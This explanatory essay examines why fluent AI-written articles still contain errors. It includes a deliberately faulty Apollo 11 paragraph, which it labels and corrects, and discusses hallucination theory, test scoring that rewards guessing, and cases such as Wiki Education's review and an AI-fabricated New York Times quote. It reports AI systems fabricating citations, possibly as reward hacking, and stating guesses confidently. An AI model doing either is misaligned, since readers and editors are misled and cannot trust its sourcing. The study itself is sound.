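# Why fluent generated articles still need checking: writing quality, accuracy and editorial review

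## What an informative article has to get right

People read informative articles, such as news stories, encyclopedia entries, reports and explainers, to find out how things are. Computers can now write them. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word, using statistical patterns from a very large body of text. A deep research system uses a language model to search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. Both can produce prose that a reader would take for a professional's and still get facts, sources or reasoning wrong.

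The paragraph below is a constructed example about Apollo 11, the first crewed landing on the Moon. It contains five deliberate faults to illustrate what an article can get wrong.

> Apollo 11 left Cape Kennedy on 16 July 1969 and splashed down in the Pacific on 24 July, ending a ten-day flight that put the first people on the Moon. While Jim Lovell circled overhead in the command module Columbia, Neil Armstrong took manual control of the lander, Eagle, and steered it past a crater full of boulders. His heart rate reached 150 beats a minute during the descent, according to NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview*. Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin spent 21 hours and 36 minutes on the lunar surface, planting a flag, setting up instruments and gathering samples. They brought home 47.5 kilograms of rock and soil.

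Most readers would probably let this pass. The grammar is sound, the events come in a sensible order, and the tone suits an encyclopedia.

The sample weight is wrong, however. *Lunar Samples* (Allton, 2009), a short paper from NASA's Johnson Space Center, reports that Apollo 11 returned 58 samples weighing 21.5 kilograms. That is a little over 47 pounds, so the false figure is roughly the weight in pounds with the metric unit attached. The man in Columbia was Michael Collins; NASA lists Lovell as the mission's backup commander. The launch and splashdown dates are correct, but they are eight days apart, not ten. NASA gives the exact duration as 8 days, 3 hours and 18 minutes.

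The sentence about Armstrong's heart rate is true, but the overview it cites doesn't mention his heart rate. NASA's mission report records a range of 100 to 150 beats a minute during the descent. NASA's *EP-72 Log of Apollo 11*, a timeline of the flight, records a rise from a normal 77 to 156.

The remaining figure, 21 hours and 36 minutes, comes from NASA and covers the whole time between landing and lift-off, most of which the two men spent inside Eagle. NASA's *Apollo 11 (CSM Columbia and LM Eagle)* puts the moonwalk at 2 hours and 31 minutes. The flag, the instruments and the samples come directly after the longer figure, which leads a reader to picture nearly a full day of work outdoors. The mistake is easy to make because NASA's mission report uses "on the lunar surface" for the time outside only, which was 2 hours 14 minutes for Armstrong and 1 hour 42 minutes for Aldrin. A writer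 could therefore mislead readers even with a number taken from an official document.

### Five qualities

Fluency is how well a text reads, judged by its grammar, flow, tone and organisation without checking any facts. Accuracy is whether its statements are true. The constructed paragraph is fluent, but it is wrong about Lovell, the 47.5 kilograms and the ten days.

A claim is verifiable if readers can find it in the cited source. The sentence about Armstrong's heart rate cites a real source that doesn't contain the claim, a fault editors call failed verification.

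A text is internally consistent if its statements can all be true together and its conclusions follow from them. Readers can find the fault in the opening sentence without a source by subtracting 16 from 24, but the subtraction doesn't show whether a date or the duration is wrong. Coverage is the share of the important facts on a subject that the text includes. Even with all five planted faults corrected, the paragraph would still omit the landing date (20 July) and the fact that Armstrong stepped out first.

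Definitions matter because researchers use the same words for different things. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) point out in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* that two experiments reporting a "fluency" score do not necessarily measure the same aspect of quality.

The misleading duration fits these definitions less neatly than the other faults do, since every word of it is true. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, found the same problem in basketball reports generated from tables of game statistics. One report, about a win for the Memphis Grizzlies, credits a Grizzlies player with 18 points and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas played for the other team. Thomson and Reiter classify this accuracy error as a context error, a phrase that causes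 a wrong inference because of what surrounds it. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) also puts misleading passages in a separate category from incorrect facts and statements that nobody can check. It seems right to treat the Apollo sentence as an error too, because what a reasonable reader takes from the words has to be true.

A text can pass on any one of the five qualities and fail on another:

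| Passes on | Fails on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Accuracy | Jim Lovell circles overhead in Columbia. |
| Accuracy | Verifiability | Armstrong's heart rate reaches 150, with a citation to an overview that contains no heart rate. |
| Verifiability | Accuracy | Armstrong steps onto the Moon 109 hours and 42 minutes after launch. The figure is in the overview from NASA, and it is about 18 minutes too late. |
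| Internal consistency | Accuracy | The splashdown moves to 26 July. The ten days now agree with the dates, and both the date and the duration are false. |
| Accuracy | Coverage | The whole article reads: "Apollo 11 left Cape Kennedy on 16 July 1969." |
| Coverage | Fluency | Every important fact of the mission appears, in random order and half of them without verbs. |

The qualities are not fully independent. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, so a wholly accurate text never contradicts itself. It can still contain bad reasoning, as in "All three astronauts were born in 1930, so Collins stayed in orbit." Both statements are true, but the first doesn't explain the second.

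Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen who has worked on text generation since before 1990, uses a coarser division. In *Accuracy, Fluency, and Utility* (2019), he judges a generated text on its linguistic quality (fluency), its accuracy, and its utility, meaning whether it helps someone do a task or otherwise achieves its purpose. Coverage is part of utility. If a program has 100,000 pieces of data and ten of them are essential to the user's task, utility depends heavily on whether the text includes those ten. A corrected Apollo paragraph would be of little use to a pupil who wanted to know who walked on the Moon first.

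Reiter warns against testing for fluency alone because a system could do well by taking an old human-written story about a similar match and swapping in the new names and perhaps the new score. The result would read beautifully, but its content would be bogus. If the test measured only accuracy, a system could do well with a template that prints ten correct facts from the data. Reiter does accept testing for utility alone, reasoning that a system works if its texts are useful.

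That last point is harder to apply to published articles because utility depends on the task, and a news story or an encyclopedia entry has thousands of readers with different tasks, most of them unknown to the writer. Reiter partly concedes this, suggesting that in automatic journalism it may make sense to measure the share of key insights directly, which is coverage, as a fourth dimension.

### True in the world, or faithful to the source

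Reiter's definition of accuracy requires everything in a text to be true and to be derivable from the input data or general knowledge. A statement can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Suppose a program writes up a basketball game from data that doesn't include the venue, and describes it as a home game for Team A. If the game was in fact played in Team A's arena, the statement is true, but the program had no basis for it. Reiter's rule in 2019 was to count such a lucky guess as an error.

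A year later Thomson and Reiter adopted the opposite rule. In their example, a system with no information about the Phoenix Suns' next game writes that it will be away at the Boston Celtics. They call the sentence pure hallucination, but they would not mark it as an error if the Suns really did play in Boston next. They think that truth in the world is closer to what users want. They add that an annotator who knows basketball can look up what happened in any resource, without working out what was in the program's data. They acknowledge that others disagree.

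The choice of rule affects ordinary inferences as well as unlikely guesses. Suppose the data list a game as a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies, and the report says it was played in Memphis. That inference is usually correct, but the league stages some games abroad. Under a strict reading of the 2019 rule, naming the city is always an error, while under the 2020 rule it is an error only in the rare case that the game was played elsewhere.

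The 2020 rule looks right for someone reading a single article, since a true sentence does them no harm. But an editor deciding whether to trust the next hundred articles from the same system has reason to care about a lucky guess, because a system that guesses will sometimes be wrong, and its wrong guesses will look just like its right ones. It makes sense to judge truth and support separately, and to record the lucky guess as true but unsupported.

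A faithful answer can also be false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), Meta's test of language models, separates factuality, which is correctness against the world, from hallucination, which it defines as inconsistency with what the model had access to in its training data or input. In one example, a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. By late 2024 the answer was false, because Paris had held the Games, but it was consistent with the information the model had, so *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination. In a paired example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars. When a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the source.

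Definitions of hallucination differ. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a classification that counts contradicting known facts as one kind of hallucination. "Hallucination rates" from different studies may therefore count different things.

Reputable sources also contain errors. According to NASA's overview of Apollo 11, Armstrong stepped onto the Moon about 109 hours and 42 minutes after launch. NASA's log lists the launch at 9:32 a.m. on 16 July and the first step at 10:56 p.m. on 20 July, a difference of 109 hours and 24 minutes. Apollo in Real Time, a website that replays the mission's recordings, matches that figure to within half a minute. Aldrin was speaking from the surface at about 109 hours and 43 minutes, so someone may have mistaken his time for Armstrong's. The overview also describes a television broadcast "from the surface of the moon" on 19 July,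 a day before anyone landed. According to the log, the crew made this broadcast from orbit, showing the surface. The overview also gives the two men seven hours of sleep before lift-off from the Moon, but according to the mission report they slept very little.

A writer who copied any of these statements and cited the overview would publish something false, even though the citation would check out. Worse sources do more damage. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which places generated summaries above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The source was real and contained the claim, which is all that checking a citation establishes, so somebody still has to judge whether the source is right.

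### What good prose is evidence of

Readers have long taken good prose as a sign that the writer knew the subject. With human writers this was reasonable to a degree, because clear writing and knowledge tend to come out of the same work. To write a clear paragraph about the descent to the Moon, a person usually has to read about it, work out the order of events and revise the draft, and each step is a chance to notice that Lovell did not take part. Writers also tended to become vague or clumsy where they were unsure. Good prose was still weak evidence of knowledge, since some skilled writers bluff well and many careful experts write badly.

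Good prose is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that it is more common in accurate articles than in inaccurate ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of accurate human-written articles read well and 45 per cent of inaccurate ones do. If a reader thinks an article has a 50 per cent chance of being accurate and then finds that it reads well, the reader should raise that estimate to about 67 per cent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45)). Now suppose that a machine writes the articles, and that 99 per cent of the accurate ones and 98 per cent of the inaccurate ones read well. The estimate should then rise only to about 50.3 per cent, so good prose is almost no evidence of accuracy, even though more of the articles are well written.

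The second pair of numbers is invented, but it roughly describes the present situation. Reiter (2026) writes in *NLG Evaluation* that texts from language models are "almost always fluent and readable". The models produce fluent text by predicting likely words, which works as smoothly for false sentences as for true ones.

Errors from older systems were easier to notice. In one of the machine-written basketball reports that Thomson and Reiter examined in their pilot work, a player's efforts brought the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a record of 118 wins and no defeats. Readers don't need to follow basketball to distrust that, but nothing in the sentence about Lovell would make them suspicious.

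Readers still seem to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. Shao cites work in which people base their trust in AI on fluency, tone and apparent authority, and often overlook accuracy when nobody corrects the text. Shao acknowledges that the idea that fluent machine errors persuade people more than human errors do is still speculative. Either way, readers have lost fluency as a clue to accuracy, even if good prose doesn't sway them. According to Reiter, people who evaluate generated text professionally now put less weight on readability and more on accuracy, omissions and whether a text suits its context.

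## How a language model writes sentences that read well and are false

Developers make a language model in two stages, each of which leads to false sentences in its own way. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting it so that it gives more probability to the words that came next. In post-training, they turn the resulting base model, which just continues whatever text it receives, into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

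During training, a language model sees verbs that agree with their subjects billions of times, and it sees the usual opening of a biography often enough to reproduce it without a mistake. But a particular fact may appear in only one document or in none. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Larger models learned more of the rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

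### A little-known person's birth date

Suppose a base model has to continue the sentence "Edna Thorley, the town clerk, was born on". Thorley is invented, and her birth date is nowhere in the training text. The model has learned that a date comes next, so it might give dates 99 per cent of the probability, spread roughly evenly over 365 candidates at about 0.27 per cent each. For Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears in many documents, it might give 98 per cent to 14 March alone. (All these percentages are illustrative.) The program then picks a continuation at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and produces "Edna Thorley, the town clerk, was born on 6 August." This sentence is as grammatical and definite as the one about Einstein, but the chance that it is true is 1 in 365. The reader sees only the chosen date, not the probabilities that showed the model's uncertainty.

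Finished products can fail in much the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave a plausible one, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but the real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*.

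### Why error-free training text would not be enough

Most of that paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and their main aim was to prove that base models would make such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. The proof goes through an easier task, judging whether a given sentence is valid. Take a test in which half the sentences are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible false ones, picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. Count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false sentences, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

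error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid sentences and δ measures poor calibration. A calibrated weather forecaster is one whose 30 per cent chances of rain come true about 30 per cent of the time. Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the sentences above the threshold and the share of real text that those sentences make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

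If the judge accepts a false sentence, the model must assign that sentence a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. The judge can also err by rejecting a true sentence, which means the model assigns that sentence too little probability. But a calibrated model still assigns the rejected sentences about the right total probability, and most of that probability goes to false sentences because they far outnumber the true ones.

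For Thorley's birthday the bound is almost exact. There is one true date and 364 false ones. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725 per cent, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726 per cent.

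Real training text does contain many people's birthdays. For this case, Kalai and colleagues extend the result in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Although the model did see those facts, their share is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, a method first devised by Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has recorded many species only once should expect to see new ones on the next walk.

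The 20 per cent figure is approximate because the full theorem subtracts several corrections. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. It lowers the guaranteed 20 per cent to about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 19 per cent with a billion.

The theorem also assumes that the training text has no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that each fact is random and unrelated to the others. Relaxing the first two assumptions would raise the error rate. The third matters more for articles, because many of the facts in an article can be worked out from others. Anyone who knows when Apollo 11 left and returned can work out how long it was away, and so, in principle, can a model. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make clear how much the 2023 version assumes. In that version, a "fact" is any statement that occurs in the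 source from which the training text came, and all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be facts. On those terms, they prove that a model which produces statements outside its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone will not prevent this. That seems too strong as a description of article writing, where nearly every good sentence is new and many follow from what the writer already knows, but it fits names, dates and quotations much better.

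Some experimental evidence supports the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of such facts. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases. It also made the model less well calibrated, much as the theory predicts.

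Facts that appear only once in the training data don't account for every error. People usually mention a book or paper in several places, such as the author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so few publications should appear only once, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work that Kalai's group published in *Nature* in 2026, suggests that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The same kind of weakness explains why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It processes text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly counts one.

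### Tests that reward a guess

None of this makes falsehoods inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model partway toward this. They argue that it goes no further because the tests developers use to compare and select models reward guessing.

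One study of ten influential tests found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but it may still score an honest refusal below a fair answer containing false statements. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four other well-known tests. Under such marking, a guess at a person's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while a refusal earns nothing. Developers who keep the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to keep one that guesses.

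Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much the scoring method matters. Kalai and colleagues (2026) report these results for them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the last column, each wrong answer loses a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

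On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins.

Their remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a three-point penalty, that threshold is 75 per cent. They tried this on four leading models of the time, together with a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the precaution cut errors but lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, which gives a developer a reason to leave it out. When the question included a one-point penalty, the precaution raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

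Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that the transformer, the design behind these models, only extends patterns of words and has no internal record of what information it holds. In their view, no marking scheme can therefore train it to decline to answer when it should, and only an outside checker can stop the falsehoods. They report that their checker, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail, let no false answers through.

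The results for GPT-5-mini count against the strong form of this objection. When told to make its best guess, the model answered almost every question, and 22 per cent of its answers were right. When it was free to decline, 43 per cent of the answers it gave were right. Declining at random would have left accuracy at 22 per cent, so the model must have declined more often on questions it would have got wrong. A narrower version of the objection still holds, because a birth date that was never in the training text has to come from outside the model, whatever the marking scheme.

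### Training on human preferences

In a common form of post-training, annotators compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Kalai and colleagues credit this method with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But an annotator who looks nothing up can judge only what is visible in the answer, and may well prefer "She was born on 6 August" to "I could not find a date". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, the reward model learns that preference, and the language model then learns to sound sure.

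Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied the appearance of being well sourced, which is closely related to a confident tone. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some fresh from pretraining and others from later stages. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8 per cent before post-training to 56.7 per cent after it. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the base models as a group. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model using only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86 per cent of the time, and a further test showed that it was rewarding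 the number of citations.

So a judge who counts sources without opening them would favour answers with more fabrications. Naboulsi's answer to whether such judging caused the fabrications is "possibly, but not proven". The post-trained models may simply have been better at following instructions, and they were instructed to supply sources. Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

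### Contradictions across pages

Trigram models, the standard in the 1980s and 1990s, show how a text can read smoothly and still be inconsistent. They chose each word based only on the two before it. Such a model cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", because the only words it can use to choose between "her" and "his" are "out of". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must get at least half of such sentences wrong, even though every run of three words would still be good English.

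Current models can take in many thousands of words and rarely fail to use text that far back. In a long article, though, the most likely next sentence still depends mainly on what is nearby, such as the subject of the paragraph, the last person named and the usual form of such passages. Suppose an article gives Thorley's birth year as 1912 on page 1 and has her retiring at 65 in 1974 on page 12. Each sentence suits its own paragraph. To notice the conflict, a writer has to compare the two and work out that she turned 65 in 1977. The number of possible conflicts also grows much faster than the text. Twenty claims make 190 pairs that might conflict, and two hundred make 19,900. If a program has the model write each section separately, or from shortened notes, the model may not have the earlier wording. A date missing from the notes may then come out differently each time, as Kalai's birthday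 did.

Errors can also build up without any contradiction. A model writes each sentence to fit the text so far, including its own mistakes. Once the constructed Apollo paragraph has put Jim Lovell in Columbia, the likely continuations are about Lovell, perhaps his earlier flights or what he could see from orbit, and they will agree with one another. Kalai and colleagues mention this "snowballing" among the causes that other researchers have proposed, but they don't blame word-by-word writing as such, since people also speak one word at a time. A careful human writer also goes back over the draft, and a program can have a model do that too, with mixed success.

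### What search and citations change

Many systems now search before they write, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The program finds passages on the web or in a document collection and gives them to the model with the question, so that it can answer from them. This helps most with facts the model remembers poorly. If an obituary gives Thorley's birth date, the model can copy it instead of guessing among 365 days. *Long-Tail Knowledge* found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. They add that standard grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing, and that searching may not help with miscalculation.

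The model still writes by prediction, however, and in many systems it predicts the citation marks too. Nothing in that process guarantees that a sentence matches the passage cited for it. Suppose the search for Thorley returns an obituary, a parish register and a census entry. The obituary says she died on 9 March 1984 aged 71, so the model subtracts and writes that she was born in 1913. But her age fits any birth date from 10 March 1912 to 9 March 1913, and about four-fifths of those days fall in 1912. The census entry is for a different Edna Thorley in another town, and the draft gives the clerk that woman's birthplace. The parish register has the right birth date, which the draft states correctly but credits to the obituary, which gives only her age. That last fault is failed verification, as with Armstrong's heart rate.

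Anyone who looked for an invented obituary would find that it didn't exist. These sources all exist, so someone has to read them closely to see what went wrong. Errors can occur even with a good collection of sources. Naboulsi notes that a legal research tool with access to a database of cases may still retrieve the wrong case.

### Making doubtful claims less specific

Refusing to answer suits a single question better than an article, where one sentence may contain both a well-supported claim and an unsupported one. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose a middle course, called selective abstraction, in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* The model writes a draft, splits it into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. The program keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold,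 or drops the claim if none does, and the model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous prose. For example, "born on 6 August 1912" might become "born in 1912" or "born in the early twentieth century".

Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which in February 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the Solar System. The telescope had taken such pictures, but the first ones were taken nearly two decades earlier, so only the word "first" made the sentence false.

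They measure what the vagueness costs by how far a claim narrows the field:

information = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of people in all)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the city with the country loses about 30 per cent of the claim's information.

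The researchers tested the method on five models, using 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects, and had a program check the claims against Wikipedia. For a given amount of information kept, making doubtful claims vaguer generally left fewer unsupported claims than deleting them. Their summary measure of risk, averaged over different amounts of information kept, was 21 per cent lower for the biographies and 13 per cent lower for the other questions. Much of the benefit seems to come from handling claims one at a time. The average gain was 7 to 8 per cent over a simpler method that only asked the model to revise each doubtful claim, and one model showed no gain on biographies.

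A high threshold makes the text safer but less informative, because it makes true details vaguer along with false ones. In the extreme case, "Edna Thorley was a person" is certainly true but scores zero for informativeness. Human and machine judges generally preferred the vaguer versions in these experiments, though how strongly depended on the model. A reader looking for Thorley's birth date would presumably prefer the more specific version. The method also relies on the model's own confidence ratings. If the model rated 6 August at 95 per cent, the date would go into the article unchanged, even if it was wrong.

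## The errors found in fluent generated articles

Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, most of them university students, and brings in about 19 per cent of all new active editors on the English edition. In the first half of 2025 its staff kept finding bold words and bulleted lists in odd places, which are common signs of chatbot text. Other editors can easily fix formatting, so the staff worried more about whether the text was accurate. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes how they checked this.

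### Invented sources, and real ones that lack the claim

Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, listed all 3,078 new articles its programmes had produced since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6 per cent. None of these dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the share flagged rose from term to term after that. About half the staff then spent a month reviewing the 178 articles by hand.

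The reviewers expected to find citations to sources that didn't exist, but only 7 per cent of the articles, about a dozen, had any. More than two-thirds, at least 119 articles, failed verification because the sources they cited were real and looked relevant but didn't support the text. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

An invented source is much easier to catch than a real one that doesn't support the claim. A reviewer searches for the title or clicks the link and finds nothing, which takes perhaps half a minute and requires no knowledge of the subject. When the source is real, the search succeeds and the title suits the sentence, so the reviewer has to read the source to find the error. Reading is slow, especially when the claim is missing, because the reviewer has to continue to the end to rule it out. For an article with 40 citations, searching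 for each source for half a minute takes 20 minutes, while reading each one for ten minutes takes nearly seven hours.

Most of the edits that Wiki Education's staff eventually removed had seemed acceptable on a quick look. Cleaning up the articles took far more time than the editors had probably spent creating them. The organisation concluded that its staff could have researched and written the articles in less time than it takes to verify generated ones.

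It also states, a little too strongly, that nobody can tell whether a claim is true when it fails verification. The claim may well be true, and another source may confirm it. But the citation doesn't help, so someone has to research the claim from scratch or cut it.

The two-thirds figure is a share of articles, not of claims, and Pangram chose the articles. Any generated text that Pangram missed went unchecked, and it could have been better or worse. The articles date from late 2022 to mid-2025, so many of them must have come from models that are now old. Most importantly, Wiki Education reports no similar check of human-written articles. Students also cite carelessly, so some of these failures might have happened without AI. People working from their own reading seem unlikely to often write articles in which nearly every citation fails, but that is a guess without a comparison group.

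Newer models have not solved the problem. Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that chatbots still frequently cite sources that don't contain the claim, though it gives no new count. Wiki Education now allows flagged text back into Wikipedia only if the writer can show the supporting passage for each claim.

Invented sources are also uncommon when a program supplies the model with documents. Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write articles from a fixed set of web pages. Only 2.3 per cent of the web addresses it cited came from outside the set. A reviewer who checked only whether the sources existed would have found little wrong with those articles.

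### Invented people

Checking that a person exists can be harder than checking that a book does, because many real people leave little trace online. The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist. The outlet suspected nothing until the author sent an invoice that didn't match the name, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases for the trade magazine Press Gazette. Wired had caught a supposed freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before.

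Somebody presumably invented these authors on purpose, so the cases are frauds rather than model errors. Even so, professional editors accepted the articles, and the false authors were discovered only through the paperwork, which shows how hard they were to detect from the prose. To check a person, an editor needs a source independent of the article and its author, such as the person's employer, reached on a number from the employer's own website. The same check works for an expert or witness quoted in an article.

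### A summary in quotation marks

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling, in a March speech, politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". The article ran on page A7 in print, and the quotation stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

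The paper then corrected the remark it had attributed to Poilievre. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the editors' note, which describes the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the AI had "rendered as a quotation". The editors replaced the remark with words from a speech Poilievre gave in April, and added that he had not called the politicians turncoats in that speech. They also wrote: "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned."

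A summary such as "Poilievre disapproves of politicians who switch parties" is true if it fairly describes his position. Quotation marks add the claim that he used those exact words, which can be false even when the summary is fair. An invented quotation of this kind tends to sound right because it starts from a description of what the speaker thinks, so knowing Poilievre's politics would have been little help in spotting it.

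Checking a transcript or recording exposes a false quotation. Searching a transcript for "turncoats" takes seconds, but only if the checker has the right speech, and here the article placed the remark in March while the genuine quotations came from April. A quotation with one or two altered words takes longer to check, because a search for a distinctive word may succeed and the checker then has to compare the rest word by word. If the checker finds no record, the editor can still report the view without quotation marks, provided some source supports it.

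### Numbers, names and dates

*The Sacramento Bee* uses an AI tool called CSA to help produce evening news round-ups, some of which have mixed up the days of the week, according to *Columbia Journalism Review*. The *Bee* changed another article made with the tool because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. *Columbia Journalism Review* treats these mistakes as fairly minor. A wrong day usually is minor, but attributing a statement to the wrong witness could change what a reader believes about an event.

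Most details of this kind have one definite answer, so they are easy to check. For example, 14 April 2026 was a Tuesday, so anyone with a calendar can find the mistake in a draft that mentions "Wednesday 14 April 2026". The attribution to the witnesses is harder to check because readers can't look up anonymous people. Only someone with the reporter's notes or the original story can correct it.

The checker has to verify a number's unit and what it measures, as well as its digits. The constructed Apollo paragraph puts the wrong unit on the sample weight and applies the figure of 21 hours and 36 minutes to the wrong period.

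### Contradictions within the text

Some wrong numbers can be found only by comparing them with each other. *ReportLogic* (2026), a test of the reasoning in deep research reports, describes a generated report on social stratification in China in which each figure was reasonable alone but the figures were inconsistent with each other. Its analysis of the weakest reports found that such inconsistencies, missing links between sections and a lack of grounds for important inferences did the most damage, and that poor surface fluency did much less.

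*TVIR* (2026), another test of generated research reports, instructs its grader to count a contradiction only if the statements would still conflict with every citation deleted. The grader must ignore whether the statements are true. Using two names for the same thing doesn't count unless it leads to a direct conflict.

The largest of these counts comes from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. It used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to pull out passages that might conflict, compare them in pairs and quote the evidence for each contradiction. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

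| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. The judge found no contradictions in more than nine in ten of GPT-5's stories. So the best model of 2025 was already fairly good at avoiding contradictions, though some others were about thirty times worse.

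The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, more slowly than the number of possible conflicts, so most of the added pairs of claims seem not to contradict each other. Contradictions most often involved factual details and the order of events, and tended to fall around the middle of a story. In the two models that Li and colleagues examined for this, the model also spread its probability over more possible words in contradictory passages, much as it would for an unknown person's birthday.

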